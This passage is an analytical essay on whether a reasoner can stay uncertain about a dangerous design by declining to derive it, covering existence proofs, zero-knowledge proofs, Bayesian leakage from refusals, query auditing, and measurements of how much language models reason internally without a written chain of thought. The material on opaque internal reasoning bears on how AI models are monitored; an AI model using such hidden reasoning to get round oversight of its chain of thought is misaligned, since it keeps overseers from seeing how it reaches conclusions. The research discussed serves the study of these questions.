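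Other people's results are the hardest evidence to exclude, because the reasoner can use them without calculating anything. It can read that experts believe a conjecture, that a checker has accepted a proof, or that the holder of a proof has passed a zero-knowledge test, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A reasoner that refused to look at any argument about the Riemann hypothesis could still have gone from fairly confident to nearly certain on 21 November 2026 by reading the Lean community's announcement. How much it should trust expert opinion alone depends on the subject. A conjecture about primes with a good heuristic argument and trillions of checked cases can deserve a confidence of 0.99, but a conjecture that no better algorithm exists probably doesn't if its main support is that nobody has found one.

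## Does being sure that a design exists give the reasoner the design?

For someone who only wants to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, near-certainty is almost as good as a proof. Near-certainty that something exists is often less useful, because people usually want the thing itself. Someone who is sure that a working engine design exists still can't build the engine without the design.

### Existence without the object

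In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that good codes exist for sending messages over noisy lines. A code is a rule for adding extra bits (0s and 1s) to a message to protect it from errors. Suppose a line flips each bit with probability 0.11. Shannon's theorem implies that some codes for this line need only slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit, and that their errors become as rare as one likes if the message is encoded in long enough blocks.

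Shannon showed that these codes exist without constructing them. He imagined choosing a code at random and calculated the average error rate over all the choices. If the average is one in a million, at least one code must do that well, since they can't all be worse than average. At least 99% of the codes must also have an error rate of one in 10,000 or lower, because otherwise the codes with higher error rates would push the average above one in a million.

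Anyone could get a good code by picking one at random, but it would be useless in practice. If each block of 1,000 bits carried 400 bits of message, the receiver would have to compare each block with 2^400 possibilities, or about 10^120, because a random code has no structure to help. Engineers had no practical codes close to Shannon's limit until the 1990s, except for a family that Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s. Most engineers forgot about that family because the computers of the time couldn't handle it.

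An attacker who intercepts an encrypted file knows that a key to it exists but has almost no chance of guessing it. If the key is a random string of 128 bits, the attacker's credence that any particular string is the right one is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). Testing a trillion keys a second, the attacker would need about five billion billion years on average. The credences for all the strings add up to the attacker's credence of 1 that a key exists, but that certainty doesn't make any one string more likely than the others.

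### Proving existence while hiding the object

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The next year, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to do this for colourings of a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them. A valid colouring gives each dot one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Finding one for a large graph can be very hard, though checking one is easy.

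The prover has a valid colouring and wants to convince the verifier without showing it. They repeat this round many times:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by swapping red and blue throughout, and seals each dot's new colour in its own envelope.
2. The verifier picks a line at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes for the two dots that the line joins.
4. The verifier checks that the two colours differ.

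If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one line joins two dots of the same colour, whatever the prover seals in the envelopes. In a graph with 100 lines, the verifier has at least a 1/100 chance of finding such a line in each round, so a cheating prover has at most a 0.99 chance of surviving it. The chance of surviving every round falls below 1% after 459 rounds and is at most about 2 × 10^(−44) after 10,000. As with the primality test, the verifier's confidence should also depend on how likely the claim was beforehand.

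In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours in a random order, which they could have produced themselves by picking two colours at random. The prover reshuffles the colours every time, so the verifier can't combine what they see across rounds. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have faked a record of the whole exchange without the prover's help. Faking a record is easy because the forger can choose the line before filling the envelopes. The real exchange is still convincing because the prover has to seal the envelopes before the verifier chooses a line.

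On a computer, encryption replaces the envelopes, so the secret is safe only if the verifier can't break the encryption. Assuming the verifier can't, Goldreich and colleagues extended the method to every statement whose witness a computer can check quickly, by translating each statement into a colouring problem. In principle, an engineer could prove, without showing the design, that some design of a given size passes a given computer test.

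In March 2026, Google researchers described a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and much web traffic, with fewer resources than earlier methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) reports that an attack could run on 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) with 90 million Toffoli gates, a basic kind of logical operation. The researchers withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them.

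The proof showed that a hidden circuit of the stated size gave correct results on about 9,000 random inputs. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have had about 1 chance in 8,000 of passing. But the proof also depended on Google's software, in which the security firm Trail of Bits found bugs. The firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of an even better circuit. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that one could even prove that the attack needed no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Still, a verifier who based their confidence only on the small chance of being fooled by luck would have trusted the proof too much.

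### Reading a design off yes-or-no answers

A reasoner that is sure a design exists could work out the design if it also had reliable opinions about the details. Suppose a design is a string of zeros and ones, and the reasoner can tell, for any opening string, whether some working design begins with it. The reasoner first asks whether a working design begins with 1. If so, it writes down 1, and otherwise 0. It then chooses each later symbol in the same way, keeping the earlier ones fixed. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction because it turns a search for an object into a series of yes-or-no decisions.

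For example, let a design consist of three symbols, x1, x2 and x3, where 1 counts as true and 0 as false. It works if it satisfies

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

Does a working design begin with 1? One does, so the first symbol is 1. Does one begin with 11? None does, because the second bracket makes x3 equal to 1 whenever x1 is, and the third bracket then rules out x2 = 1. The second symbol is therefore 0. Does one begin with 101? One does, so the design is 1, 0, 1. The reasoner needs only the three answers, not the reasons for them.

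Each question has to build on the earlier answers. The string 0, 1, 0 also works, so there is a working design with x1 = 1, one with x2 = 1 and one with x3 = 1. Combining these three facts gives 1, 1, 1, which doesn't work. A reasoner can therefore be right about each part separately and still be unable to put together a working design.

There are more than 10^30 possible designs of 100 symbols, but the method needs only 100 questions. The answers have to be very reliable, though. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each has a 99.99% chance, that rises to about 99%.

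If each of the 100 answers has a 0.9999 chance of being right, the chance of any error is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so it hardly matters whether the errors are independent. At 0.99 it matters a great deal. If the errors always occurred together, the whole design would be right 99% of the time, but if exactly one answer were wrong every time, the design would never be right.

Mistakes do much less harm if the reasoner can easily test finished candidates. Suppose that only one design works and that the first candidate fails the test. The reasoner can go back, reverse one answer and ask the later questions again from there. Doing this at each of the 100 places produces at most 100 more candidates and corrects any single mistake, which raises the chance of success from 37% to 74%. Reversing every pair of answers adds at most 4,950 candidates and raises it to 92%. This is practical for keys,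 because a computer can test 5,000 of them in an instant, but much less so for engines, which have to be built before they can be tested.

The same method doesn't help with the random key. The attacker's credence that the first bit is 1 is 0.5, and the same holds for each later bit. The chance of getting all 128 right is therefore 2^(−128), the same as for a blind guess.

### Where the answers would come from

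The questions about opening strings are themselves about the forbidden design, so a reasoner that isn't allowed to hold any credence about it can't answer them. But a reasoner that has declined only explicit derivations could answer each one from a hunch, and no single answer would contain the design. Even if it refused to combine the answers, someone else could ask the 100 questions and write the answers down. Anyone enforcing this restraint would have to block answers about the details as well as requests for the whole design.

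The other objection is that a reasoner can be sure a design exists without having any such hunches. The reduction supports this. For logical puzzles like the one above, a fast and reliable way to answer the yes-or-no questions would also be a fast way to find solutions, so if finding solutions is hard, answering those questions reliably must be hard too.

A reasoner who is sure that a design exists because such designs are common can easily find one, provided candidates are quick to test. According to the heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture, about one in 1,800 ways of splitting an even number near 4 × 10^18 gives two primes. A person who believes the conjecture for this reason can find such a split by trying a few thousand at random, since testing for primes is quick. By a similar argument about SHA-256, only about one input among 2^256 is expected to produce all zeros, so being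 sure that one exists doesn't make it easy to find.

Factoring is an even clearer case of knowing that an answer exists without having found it. Everyone knew from the start that each number in the RSA challenge, a public factoring contest, was the product of two primes. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 in September 2026, using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software. The work took ten days on many graphics processors and would have taken a single one about 30 years. Reliable answers to about 450 questions about how the smaller factor began would have been enough to find it.

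However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it largely because nobody has found a fast method, and beliefs of that kind proved unreliable in 2026, including in cryptography, where AI systems found several weaknesses. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). This cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind reduced the resources needed to attack old 1,024-bit RSA keys, although keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

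Another discovery was more like Shannon's codes. Anthropic published a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind some newer encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as the lattices are enlarged in a certain way. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against the smallest versions in use. OpenAI's fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which Szeider analysed, is also useless in practice.

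In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that weakening a hardness assumption isn't the same as breaking a system built on it. Even a proof that P = NP would threaten encryption only if it led to methods that were fast enough in practice. The review group nevertheless expects others to improve the lattice attack soon, so an attack that is useless now may still lead to a useful one.

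### What it is worth to know that something is possible

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and not in the new post-quantum standards. The public now knows that the weaknesses exist and has a few clues about where they are, but doesn't know what they are.

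News like this can be valuable even without clues, because it affects who searches and for how long. Suppose a search costs $20 million, has an even chance of finding the design if one exists, and would yield $100 million if it succeeded. A team with a credence of 0.1 that the design exists shouldn't start, because its expected return is only $5 million. At a credence of 0.99, the expected return is $49.5 million. Confidence also keeps people searching longer. After searching half the possibilities in vain, someone who started at 0.5 should drop to a credence of about 0.33, but someone who started at 0.99 only to about 0.98.

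Google kept its circuits hidden, but about two months later Schrottenloher (2026) published comparable ones in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement behind Google's circuits, now thinks that publishing openly would have been better. Two of his reasons, given in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), are that refusing to share a solution draws attention to the problem, and that just knowing a solution exists can sometimes be enough to find it.

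Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The story is weak evidence that confidence helps, because people don't tell stories about students who made the same mistake and got nowhere. The Google case isn't a clean test either. Gidney says that his team's earlier papers had revealed the key idea and that Schrottenloher found it there. The announcement also included exact qubit and gate counts, so other researchers knew how good a circuit to aim for.

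Further work continued to improve the circuits after the design was public. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) records that on 12 November the leading entry in ecdsa.fail, a public contest, used 1,227 qubits and an average of about 720,000 Toffoli gates. Google's circuit with a similar number of qubits used about 2.7 million Toffoli gates.

The atomic bomb is the classic historical case. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that the most important thing anyone could reveal about atomic explosives was that they exist, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. The experience of ten captured German nuclear scientists provides some support for this. They were being held at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations, when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio in August 1945.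 That evening Werner Heisenberg gave a rough argument that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later he presented a largely correct theory to his colleagues in a lecture, with a far smaller estimate of the uranium needed.

The news helped Heisenberg because it showed that a discouraging calculation had to be wrong somewhere. But the news also included the power of the explosion and other hints, and historians still disagree about how much he had worked out during the war. And he was no closer to having any uranium-235.

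The Soviet Union knew much more than that an atomic bomb was possible, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. It still didn't test a copy until August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, so even Fuchs's description saved them only a few years. They spent much of the time finding uranium and making plutonium, which they would have had to do with or without the description.

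In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets to design, but not build, a nuclear bomb. In under three years they produced a credible plutonium design. They knew from the start that such bombs worked, but they also had two decades of published physics, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge alone helped them. It does suggest that keeping a blueprint secret offers limited protection once capable people know that the device is possible and have most of the background.

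The fourth premise of the argument against relying on restraint is that the danger comes with the confident belief. This is true of a private fact, such as whether someone has a certain illness, because the conclusion is what needs protecting. It isn't generally true of designs. Near-certainty that a design exists helps a team with money and a promising approach a great deal, but it gives almost no help to someone guessing a 128-bit key. However, a reasoner that is nearly certain of each successive detail, given the ones before, in effect has the design. A reasoner that declines to derive a design therefore lacks it only while its hunches about the details are poor, and the more easily it can test candidates, the poorer those hunches have to be.

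## Does the decision to decline reveal the answer?

Refusing to work on a design can also improve a reasoner's hunches about it. Suppose an AI begins to work out whether a new kind of engine would run, and stops when the answer starts to look dangerous. Anyone who knows why it stopped, including the AI, has learned something about the engine. How much they have learned depends on a rule that connects what a reasoner believes now with what it expects to believe later.

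### Believing now what one expects to believe later

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their later selves as experts. He called the principle Reflection, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it in a form equivalent to

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

A woman who is certain that tomorrow she will give A a credence of 0.99 should therefore give it 0.99 today. If she isn't sure what she will think tomorrow, her credence today should be the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks there is a 25% chance that her credence will be 0.9 and a 75% chance that it will be 0.1, it should be 0.3 today.

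Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the woman is 50% confident today that the engine would run, but is certain that she will be 99% confident tomorrow. Today she would accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the engine runs, and tomorrow she would pay 99 cents to buy it back. She loses 49 cents whether or not the engine runs.

For someone who updates by Bayes' theorem on a piece of evidence e, the averaging follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

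P(A) = P(A given e) × P(e) + P(A given not e) × P(not e).

Writers on AI often call this conservation of expected evidence. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today.

A reasoner therefore can't stay undecided about a conclusion by declining a derivation whose result it can predict. If it is 0.99 sure that the derivation would end in F, and thinks that such a derivation would be right 99% of the time, its credence in F must be at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A reasoner whose credence in F really is 0.5 can think there is at most a 0.505 chance that the derivation would raise it to 0.99 or higher, because a greater chance would push its expected credence after the derivation above 0.5. It doesn't know which way the derivation would go, so declining does deprive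 it of information.

### A logical inductor's trust in its later credences

Reflection is usually about new observations, but a derivation involves only thought. Garrabrant and colleagues prove similar results for logical inductors, the reasoners that no efficient trader can exploit. In these results, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on are statements that an efficient program can write down, and m is a day later than day n, such as day 2n. The theorem they call No Expected Net Update is that, as n grows,

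Pₙ(Sₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(Sₙ)].

The left side is the inductor's credence in Sₙ on day n. The right side is its estimate, made that same day, of what its credence in Sₙ will be on day m. The gap between them shrinks to zero.

A pair of trades shows roughly why. Suppose Sₙ costs 50 cents today but the inductor expects it to cost 99 cents on day m. A trader can buy a share of Sₙ for 50 cents and charge 99 cents for a promise to pay its price on day m. On that day, the trader sells the share and uses the money to keep the promise, gaining 49 cents overall whatever the price is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits could grow without limit.

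A second theorem, Self-Trust, is about what the inductor believes on the supposition that it will later become confident:

Eₙ[1(Sₙ) × I(Pₘ(Sₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[I(Pₘ(Sₙ) > pₙ)].

Here 1(Sₙ) equals 1 if Sₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I equals 1 when the later credence is clearly above pₙ, 0 when it is not above pₙ, and something in between when it is only just above. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Dividing both sides by the last factor shows, roughly, that the inductor's current credence in Sₙ, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This holds even if its unconditional credence in Sₙ is low today.

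The switch is gradual because of sentences about the inductor itself. Let S be "on day m, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, S is false, so the inductor should give S almost no credence conditional on exactly that. Conditional only on the later credence being extremely close to 0.5, its credence in S is about 0.5. Whether an engine would run doesn't depend on anyone's credence that it would, so this exception doesn't help someone who declines to find out.

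A developer might make an inductor stop work on a question as soon as its credence in a dangerous answer passes 0.8. Self-Trust implies that, once the inductor has learned this rule, anyone who asks it in advance how likely the answer is, given that it will stop, will get a probability of at least about 0.8.

Both theorems concern credences the inductor will actually hold. If it declines the derivation and so never reaches day m's conclusion, it has no later credence to trust. It must then judge how reliable the derivation would have been, as in the 0.98 example. Like the other theorems about logical inductors, these two guarantee nothing about a single engine.

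### What a stop gives away

Suppose an AI gives 0.5 to the claim that a dangerous design is feasible. It begins work, and its habits are such that it stops partway with probability 0.9 if the design is feasible and 0.1 if it isn't. Someone who notices that it stopped can use Bayes' theorem:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the AI carries on, the same calculation gives 0.1. Stopping and carrying on are equally likely here, so the two results still average 0.5, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

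The stop multiplies the odds on feasibility by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, raising them from 1:1 to 9:1. A second independent stop raises them to 81:1, or a credence of about 0.99. The second attempt has to be independent, for instance by approaching the design by another route, because running the same program again from the same starting point would produce the same stop and add no evidence. A low starting credence delays confidence only briefly. From 0.01, one stop raises the credence only to about 0.08, but four independent stops raise it to about 0.985.

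An AI that still remembers the partial results that made it stop learns nothing more from the fact that it stopped. Those results have already changed its credence, so it declined too late. The fact that it stopped is informative to anyone who hasn't seen the partial results, such as a user, another copy of the AI, or the same AI after it has deleted its notes. If the AI deletes its notes but keeps a record that it stopped, its credence still ends up at 0.9.

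A stricter rule reveals more. If an AI stopped whenever the design was feasible, and never otherwise, a single stop would reveal that the design was feasible. The mathematician who refuses to multiply 3 by 111 because the product is 333 has the same problem, as does a reasoner that censors its own list of theorems.

### Refusing questions about a database

Privacy researchers met the same difficulty with confidential databases. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an auditor who receives a series of questions about a list of numbers, such as the sum or the largest of some of them. Before answering each question, the auditor must check whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something private, and refuse if it would.

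Suppose the list holds three people's numbers, a, b and c, and the auditor has already said that the largest is 9. Someone now asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 7, giving it would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. If the answer is 9, the auditor gives it, because the asker still can't tell whether a or b is the 9. But the asker can work out that the auditor refuses only when c is 9, so refusing also reveals c.

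In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the questions and the answers already given, without looking at the data. The asker could make the same decision herself, so she learns nothing from a refusal. In the example, the auditor checks whether any list whose largest number is 9 would make the answer revealing. The list 4, 7, 9 would, so the auditor refuses whatever the real numbers are.

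The drawback is that the auditor refuses some questions whose answers would have been harmless. If the three numbers all differ and each is equally likely to be the 9, the answer would have given nobody's number away in two cases out of three. The auditor can still answer when no possible answer would give away anyone's number. With 100 numbers, an auditor who has given the largest overall can safely give the largest of the first 50, because every possible answer leaves at least 50 people who might hold the 9.

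### Deciding from the question alone

An AI can adopt the same remedy by deciding before it starts whether to decline, based on the question and what it already believes. This applies whether the restraint rules out one route, every explicit route or any credence. If the AI refuses every question about engines of a certain type, it refuses with probability 1 whether or not a given engine is feasible. Refusing therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the AI's credence stays at 0.5.

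Suppose people ask an AI 100 questions about such engines, and ten have dangerous answers. With the earlier stopping rates, an AI that looks at partial results stops on nine of the ten dangerous questions and nine of the 90 harmless ones, and each stop raises an observer's credence that the answer is dangerous from 0.1 to 0.5. An AI that decides from the question alone has to refuse all 100, including the 90 harmless ones, unless the wording shows which questions are dangerous.

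As a compromise, the AI could keep stopping for 90% of feasible designs and also stop, at random, for more of the others. To keep a stop from raising a credence of 0.5 above 0.6, it would have to stop for 60% of the designs that are not feasible, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead calculates what each refusal reveals and allows for it in later decisions. An AI that had to keep observers' credence below 0.95 could likewise make one informative stop, which would raise it to 0.9, but not a second. Unlike deciding from the question alone, this requires the AI to know its own stopping rates and what observers believed beforehand, and a mistake about either could let their credence exceed the limit.

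### Prohibitions that other people set

Even a rule based only on the question can reveal information about the answer if the people who wrote it knew some of the answers. Suppose an AI gives 0.01 to the claim that a certain alloy would make the engine run. It thinks its developers would forbid work on that alloy with probability 0.5 if their tests had shown that it would, and 0.005 otherwise. When the AI learns of the ban, the odds go up by a factor of 100, and its credence rises to about 0.5. If the developers know no more than the AI, their ban is no evidence about the alloy. A ban on work with all alloys also doesn't indicate which one to try, but it blocks much more work that would be useful.

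In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission in Western journals. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The silence was good evidence that the Americans took the idea of a bomb seriously, but weaker evidence that a bomb would work. His letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British research since 1941.

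### Distrusting one's later self

Several philosophers have given examples in which Reflection is bad advice. In one from William Talbott, a man is eating spaghetti and knows that he will later forget tonight's dinner. He will remember only that he has spaghetti on 10% of nights, so his later credence that he had it tonight will be 0.1. He shouldn't lower his credence to 0.1 while the plate is in front of him. David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 0.99 sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take it shouldn't believe now that she can fly.

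Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise thinks the original principle is about learning and other favourable changes of belief, which would exclude both forgetting and the drug.

Briggs makes the exception exact. A person should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will update correctly and that what she learns will be true. Otherwise she should subtract the amount by which she expects to be overconfident:

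P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r − D.

In an example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and you know he will make you certain of whatever he reports. If he doesn't know, he guesses and is right half the time. A report of heads is therefore right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Your current credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should then be 0.95, so D is 0.05.

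The betting argument needs the same exception. Before taking the drug, the woman might charge 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and afterwards buy it back for 99 cents. She is sure to lose 98 cents, but only because she correctly expects to become irrational. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from having inconsistent beliefs.

An AI that distrusts its own long derivations can use this exception, but it gains little unless the distrust is severe. If it is sure that a derivation would leave it 99% confident in the conclusion, and it expects that to be 4 percentage points too high, it should already be 95% confident.

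The example closest to declining a derivation comes from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, after three months. According to Briggs, a person who expects contrary evidence that is true and not misleading can't stand by her hypothesis just because that evidence hasn't arrived. That seems right, because what happened to the other scientists is evidence she already has. A reasoner might use the same excuse to remain undecided about a conclusion it fully expects to reach.

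Despite these objections, stopping can reveal information about the answer. The calculation that gives 0.9 uses only Bayes' theorem and a stop that has already happened, so nobody has to trust a later self. If an AI stops for a bad reason, such as nervousness about any question that mentions engines, but is equally nervous whether or not the design is feasible, its two stopping rates are equal and the stop reveals nothing. The third premise of the argument against relying on restraint, that declining stops only the derivation, therefore holds when the decision doesn't depend on the answer, but when it does, declining can itself produce the confident belief it was supposed to prevent.

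## Do people and AI models reach answers before working them out?

An AI that decides from the question alone whether to decline a derivation still has to read the question. If it already has a good idea of the answer by then, declining can't prevent it from getting that idea.

### Hunches in people

Psychologists test hunches of this kind by showing someone three words and asking whether a fourth word links them. In *Personality, Stress, and Intuition*, for example, *goat*, *pass* and *green* are all linked to *mountain*, while *spoon*, *lion* and *ticket* have nothing in common. Half of the 136 triads in that experiment had a linking word. People usually have to answer fast. In *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, the words stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and people then had 2 seconds to press a key.

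Annette Bolte and Thomas Goschke reported in 2005 that people under this sort of time pressure could tell linked triads from unlinked ones better than chance, even when they couldn't name the linking word. But they may have half known the word and not reported it. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, a brain-imaging study of 19 people, checked for this by showing them the beginning of the linking word afterwards and asking them to complete it. Sometimes people called a triad linked without knowing the word, and still couldn't complete it. This happened more often than the 33.3% expected by chance for linked triads, but not for unlinked ones, so the hunches were real, though far from near-certain.

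In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested a different hunch, the feeling of knowing an answer. They showed people arithmetic problems, repeating some many times, and gave people 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. That was too short to do either, but people picked recall more often for the problems they had practised. Then Reder and Ritter kept the numbers of a practised problem and changed the operation, as if someone who had practised 23 + 27 now saw 23 × 27. People still tended to choose recall, although they had never worked out the new answer. Their feeling of knowing came from having seen the numbers before.

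Psychologists also disagree about whether having a hunch is separate from solving the problem. *Intuition and Insight* describes two groups of researchers. One group thinks that unconscious activity gradually builds into a solution, and the other thinks that the first impression is often a hindrance that the solver must discard. If the first group is right, someone who senses that *goat*, *pass* and *green* belong together has already started to work out why.

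### Answers without written steps

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Current models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer, but researchers can tell a model to skip it and answer immediately.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. He had a model estimate how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, a selective American school mathematics contest. He then found the estimated time at which each model got half the problems right. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 it was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months.

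At that rate, reaching 30 minutes should have taken more than two years, but it took less than one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar figure from a wider set of tests. Its authors told Astra to make the final answer the first token of its reply, and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It got 77% of 897 competition mathematics problems right and 89% of 188 difficult science questions. Their best guess for its time horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on one assumption. Because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests, they added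 ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate is 19 minutes with the imaginary tests and 2.5 hours without them.

These time horizons are for being right half the time, far below 0.99. The curve that gives 19 minutes at 50% gives 1.5 minutes at 80% and, if extended to 99%, about 0.3 seconds. The curve mixes very different tasks, and Astra got all 500 of the plain arithmetic problems right, so the 0.3 seconds shouldn't be taken literally. But the curve does show how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer.

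Astra's overall accuracy also doesn't determine how confident it should be in each answer. If it can tell which 77% of its answers are right, it can be nearly certain of hundreds of them. Otherwise, it should give each answer a credence of about 0.77. Evidence from a much weaker model isn't encouraging. In *When Shallow Wins* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got 61% of a set of school problems right and was confident but wrong on 8.8%.

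### Did the model decline the derivation?

A model that writes no steps may still carry them out internally. To produce a token, it passes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how many simple operations can follow one another before the model has to write something readable. Adding four numbers takes two operations in sequence, for example, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two totals. They found a limit of at most 4,490 operations in sequence for the smallest Gemma 3 model they looked at, and at most 11,662 for the largest. One step of reasoning may take many of these operations, but that still leaves room for a short derivation.

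A developer can add depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun doing this, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's total depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tried to find out how many steps Astra can take internally by making up questions unlikely to be in its training data. One series started from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model had to count the letters in his surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version identified Belgrade less directly.

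| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani asked each version only 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the overall fall is clear. One would expect this fall from a model that works through the steps internally and can fit in only so many. A model that had memorised the answer should have done as well when asked about Einstein's birthplace as when asked about Ulm.

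An experiment with meaningless text supports the same conclusion. In the time-horizon estimate, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so Astra probably used the extra tokens to do more calculation.

Sometimes, though, a model gets the answer without going through the steps. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test with long lists of instructions, such as "subtract d from b" and "divide c by b, rounding down", which ends by asking for the value of one letter. Astra handled about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model. But the test's author noticed that on some long, simple lists Astra could predict the result with statistical tricks. For instance, repeated division tends to leave small numbers, which are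 easier to guess. When the author wrote new versions using only operations that can produce any value, every model scored lower, and Astra's lead shrank to about three times as many steps.

An instruction not to write anything can therefore fail in two ways. On the Belgrade question, Astra probably did derive the answer and just didn't write the derivation down, which is evidence that banning written steps is a poor way to make a model decline a derivation. On the long lists, it skipped at least part of the derivation and was still often right. Only this second result is evidence that a model can be confident in a conclusion it declined to derive. Both failures matter to someone who just wants to keep the model from reaching the answer.

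### Tasks that need the written steps

Models can also do almost nothing on some tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that an ordinary language model that answers without the content of its chain of thought can do no better than the best program with a fixed number of parallel stages, however the model was trained.

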